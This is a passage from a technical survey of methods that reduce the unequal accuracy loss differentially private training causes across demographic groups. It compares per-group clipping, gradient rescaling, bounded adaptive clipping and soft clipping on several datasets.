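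Researchers tested whether augmentation reduces the bias that privacy adds by rewriting between none and all of the training text. They then correlated the share rewritten with the average increase in bias over four privacy budgets. The correlation was −0.97 for how often the model used male rather than female words, −0.73 for the link between gender and occupation, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for negative sentiment. With only five shares, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.88 to be statistically significant, so only the first result is significant. In a separate test at ε = 50, augmentation removed about half of the toxicity gap that privacy had added. The models predicted text about equally well with and without augmentation, so the improvement did not come from a better model overall. This supports the idea that private training has trouble learning associations that are rare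 in the text.

Using both versions of a sentence doubles the privacy loss, just as copying the sentence would. Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss this. An engineer could avoid it by averaging the two gradients before clipping, so that the pair counts as one example. The method also needs groups that single words identify. Swapping "he" and "she" is easy, but there is no similar list of words to swap for a dialect or a social class.

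### A clipping bound for each group

DPSGD-F, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, gives each group its own clipping bound. At every step it counts, with added noise, how many of a group's gradients are longer than a base bound C₀, and sets

C_k = C₀ × (1 + (share of group k's gradients longer than C₀) / (share of all gradients longer than C₀))

The noise in the update then scales with the largest of these bounds. In the hospital's batch of 250, suppose all five of group B's gradients and half of group A's exceed C₀. Group B's bound is then 2.96C₀ and group A's is 1.98C₀. If all of group B's gradients are still clipped at the new bound, they and the noise are both 2.96 times as large as with a single bound of C₀, so group B's signal is no stronger relative to the noise. But each of its records now counts 1.5 times as much as a clipped record from group A.

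On the unbalanced digits, DPSGD-F reduced the accuracy loss from 68 points to 4.3 on the 8s and from 7.1 to 2.8 on the 2s. Overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 10.8. With a uniform clipping bound of 5, overall accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but the gap between the two digits was wider. On the original Dutch data, DPSGD-F reduced the loss from 15.3 points to 1.6 for men and from 4.7 to 0.9 for women. On Adult, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 2.9 for men and from 2.8 to 1.6 for women.

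In the digit experiment, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 8, while an average batch holds 2.3 images of the digit 8, so the bound for the group that most needs help is largely random from step to step. A more serious problem is that the gradient noise may be too small for the stated ε. Esipova and colleagues print the algorithm as its inventors coded it, and in that version the gradient noise scales with C₀, not with the largest group bound. Every group's bound is at least C₀, and the largest reached about 3C₀ on the digits, so the noise would be about a third of what the stated ε requires. Elsewhere they say the noise scales with the largest bound, so the printed version may contain an error. If it doesn't, part of the improvement came from weaker privacy.

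### Rescaling every gradient

DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the method by Esipova and colleagues cited earlier as evidence about direction error, sets a high limit Z, multiplies every gradient shorter than Z by C₀/Z, and clips the rest to length C₀. In the earlier two-parameter example, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 5), setting C₀ = 1 and Z = 5 gives (0.2, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points the same way as the original average, at a fifth of its length.

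This remedy is equivalent to ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping bound of Z and a learning rate multiplied by C₀/Z, because clipping to Z, adding noise in proportion to Z and multiplying by C₀/Z gives the same update. It therefore tests whether the clipping bound was too low. A higher bound preserves more of the signal but adds more noise, and Esipova and colleagues found that noise error rose sharply.

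The methods were compared on four datasets, with ε between 2.27 and 5.90. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group lost because of differential privacy.

| Dataset | Groups | DP-SGD | DPSGD-F | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 / 8 | 8.9 / 57.9 | 8.5 / 24.9 | 6.0 / 18.8 |
| CelebA | Without / with eyeglasses | 9.3 / 15.7 | 4.0 / 10.0 | 1.6 / 5.2 |
| Adult, balanced by sex | Women / men | 3.6 / 10.6 | 2.7 / 2.5 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
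| Dutch | Women / men | 0.4 / 3.8 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Both remedies narrowed the gap on every dataset without lowering either group's accuracy. But the DP-SGD baseline was weak, and the new method's advantage shrank once each method had its own settings.

The same comparison included a remedy by Tran and colleagues that targets closeness to the decision boundary. It adds a penalty to the loss that is largest when a group's average predicted probability is near 50%. The penalty widened the accuracy gap by one point on Adult and narrowed it by two on the Dutch data. These results are weak evidence about the effect of closeness to the boundary, because the penalty depends only on the group's average, and a group split evenly between predictions of 0% and 100% also averages 50%.

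### Keeping the bound from shrinking

Global-Adapt raises Z when more than about a tenth of the gradients in a batch are near or above it, and lowers Z otherwise. The 8s are less than 1% of a batch, so Z can keep falling even when it cuts all their gradients. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* shows that this is a general fault of adaptive bounds. As the majority's gradients shrink during training, the bound shrinks with them, until every gradient it clips has the same tiny length.

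The researchers illustrate this with a simple average of data in which 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% are near 1. The true mean is 0.4. When the bound is tiny, each value pulls the estimate with equal force, so the majority wins and the estimate goes to 0. Their remedy is a floor, C_LB:

C_next = max(C_LB, C × exp(0.2 × (b − 0.5)))

Here b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than 2.5C. The floor has to be high enough to help. In the example, a floor of 0.1 would give an estimated mean of only about 0.07, and recovering the true mean takes a floor of at least 0.6.

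Every method in the comparison was tuned, which makes this a fairer test than most. The datasets were digits with few 8s, photographs of clothing, CelebA, Adult and the Dutch census. On the digits and the clothing, an adaptive clipping bound with a floor raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over an adaptive bound without one, by 7 points over scaling every gradient to nearly the same length, and by 5 points over a fixed bound. Average accuracy across classes stayed competitive. The clothing classes are all the same size, and the hard ones are pullovers, coats and shirts, which look alike. Clipping can therefore harm a class just because it is easily confused with others, and a better bound helps that class without any rebalancing.

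### Soft clipping

*SoftAdaClip* keeps the adaptive bound but replaces the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve. It multiplies each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖), where tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 becomes 0.48, one of length 1 becomes 0.76 and one of length 10 becomes 0.997. No gradient ends up longer than C, so the privacy guarantee holds.

The curve preserves differences between long gradients only near the bound, although preserving them is its stated purpose. Gradients of length 20 and 1,000 still end up almost equally long. The main effect is to shorten gradients whose length is close to C, which are more likely to come from well-served groups. Relative to a gradient of length C, a very long gradient has at most 1.31 times the influence it would have under ordinary clipping.

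The experiments used hospital notes to predict length of stay, intensive care records to predict death, and the Adult dataset, all at ε = 8 with five runs each. The method reduced disparities between subgroups by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD and up to 48% compared with adaptive clipping, and it lowered the total loss. Reductions that large are hard to explain by a factor of 1.31 alone, so the interaction with the adaptive bound probably matters. This bound has no floor, so it could shrink in the way just described.

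### Group labels and the cost of tuning

DPSGD-F and the penalty by Tran and colleagues both need the group of every person in the training data. Esipova and colleagues point out that in regulated industries, such as healthcare and banking, it may be unlawful to use or even collect this information, and that storing it exposes people to further harm if someone steals the data. Group-specific bounds also treat groups differently by design. In the hospital example, group B gets better predictions but weaker privacy protection. Group A's records have a smaller bound under the same noise, so its members get an ε of about two thirds of group B's.

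Global-Adapt, the bounded method and SoftAdaClip don't use group labels during training. The hospital would still need labels for a test set to tell whether the gap had closed, but it could collect them from fewer volunteers.

Adaptive methods use very little of the privacy budget to count gradients at each step. If the noise multiplier for the count is ten times the one for the gradients, counting adds as much privacy loss as lowering the gradient noise multiplier by 0.5%. Searching for good settings uses far more of the budget, and every new method adds settings to search.

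The study of bounded clipping is unusual in counting the privacy loss from tuning, using Papernot and Steinke's approach. With this loss included, the floor still improved accuracy on the clothing class with the lowest accuracy at moderate and large total budgets. At small budgets the advantage was less consistent, and scaling all gradients to nearly the same length did reasonably well because it has one fewer setting to tune. A fixed floor of 0.1 came close to the best results across the five datasets, so using it would avoid the extra search on similar data.
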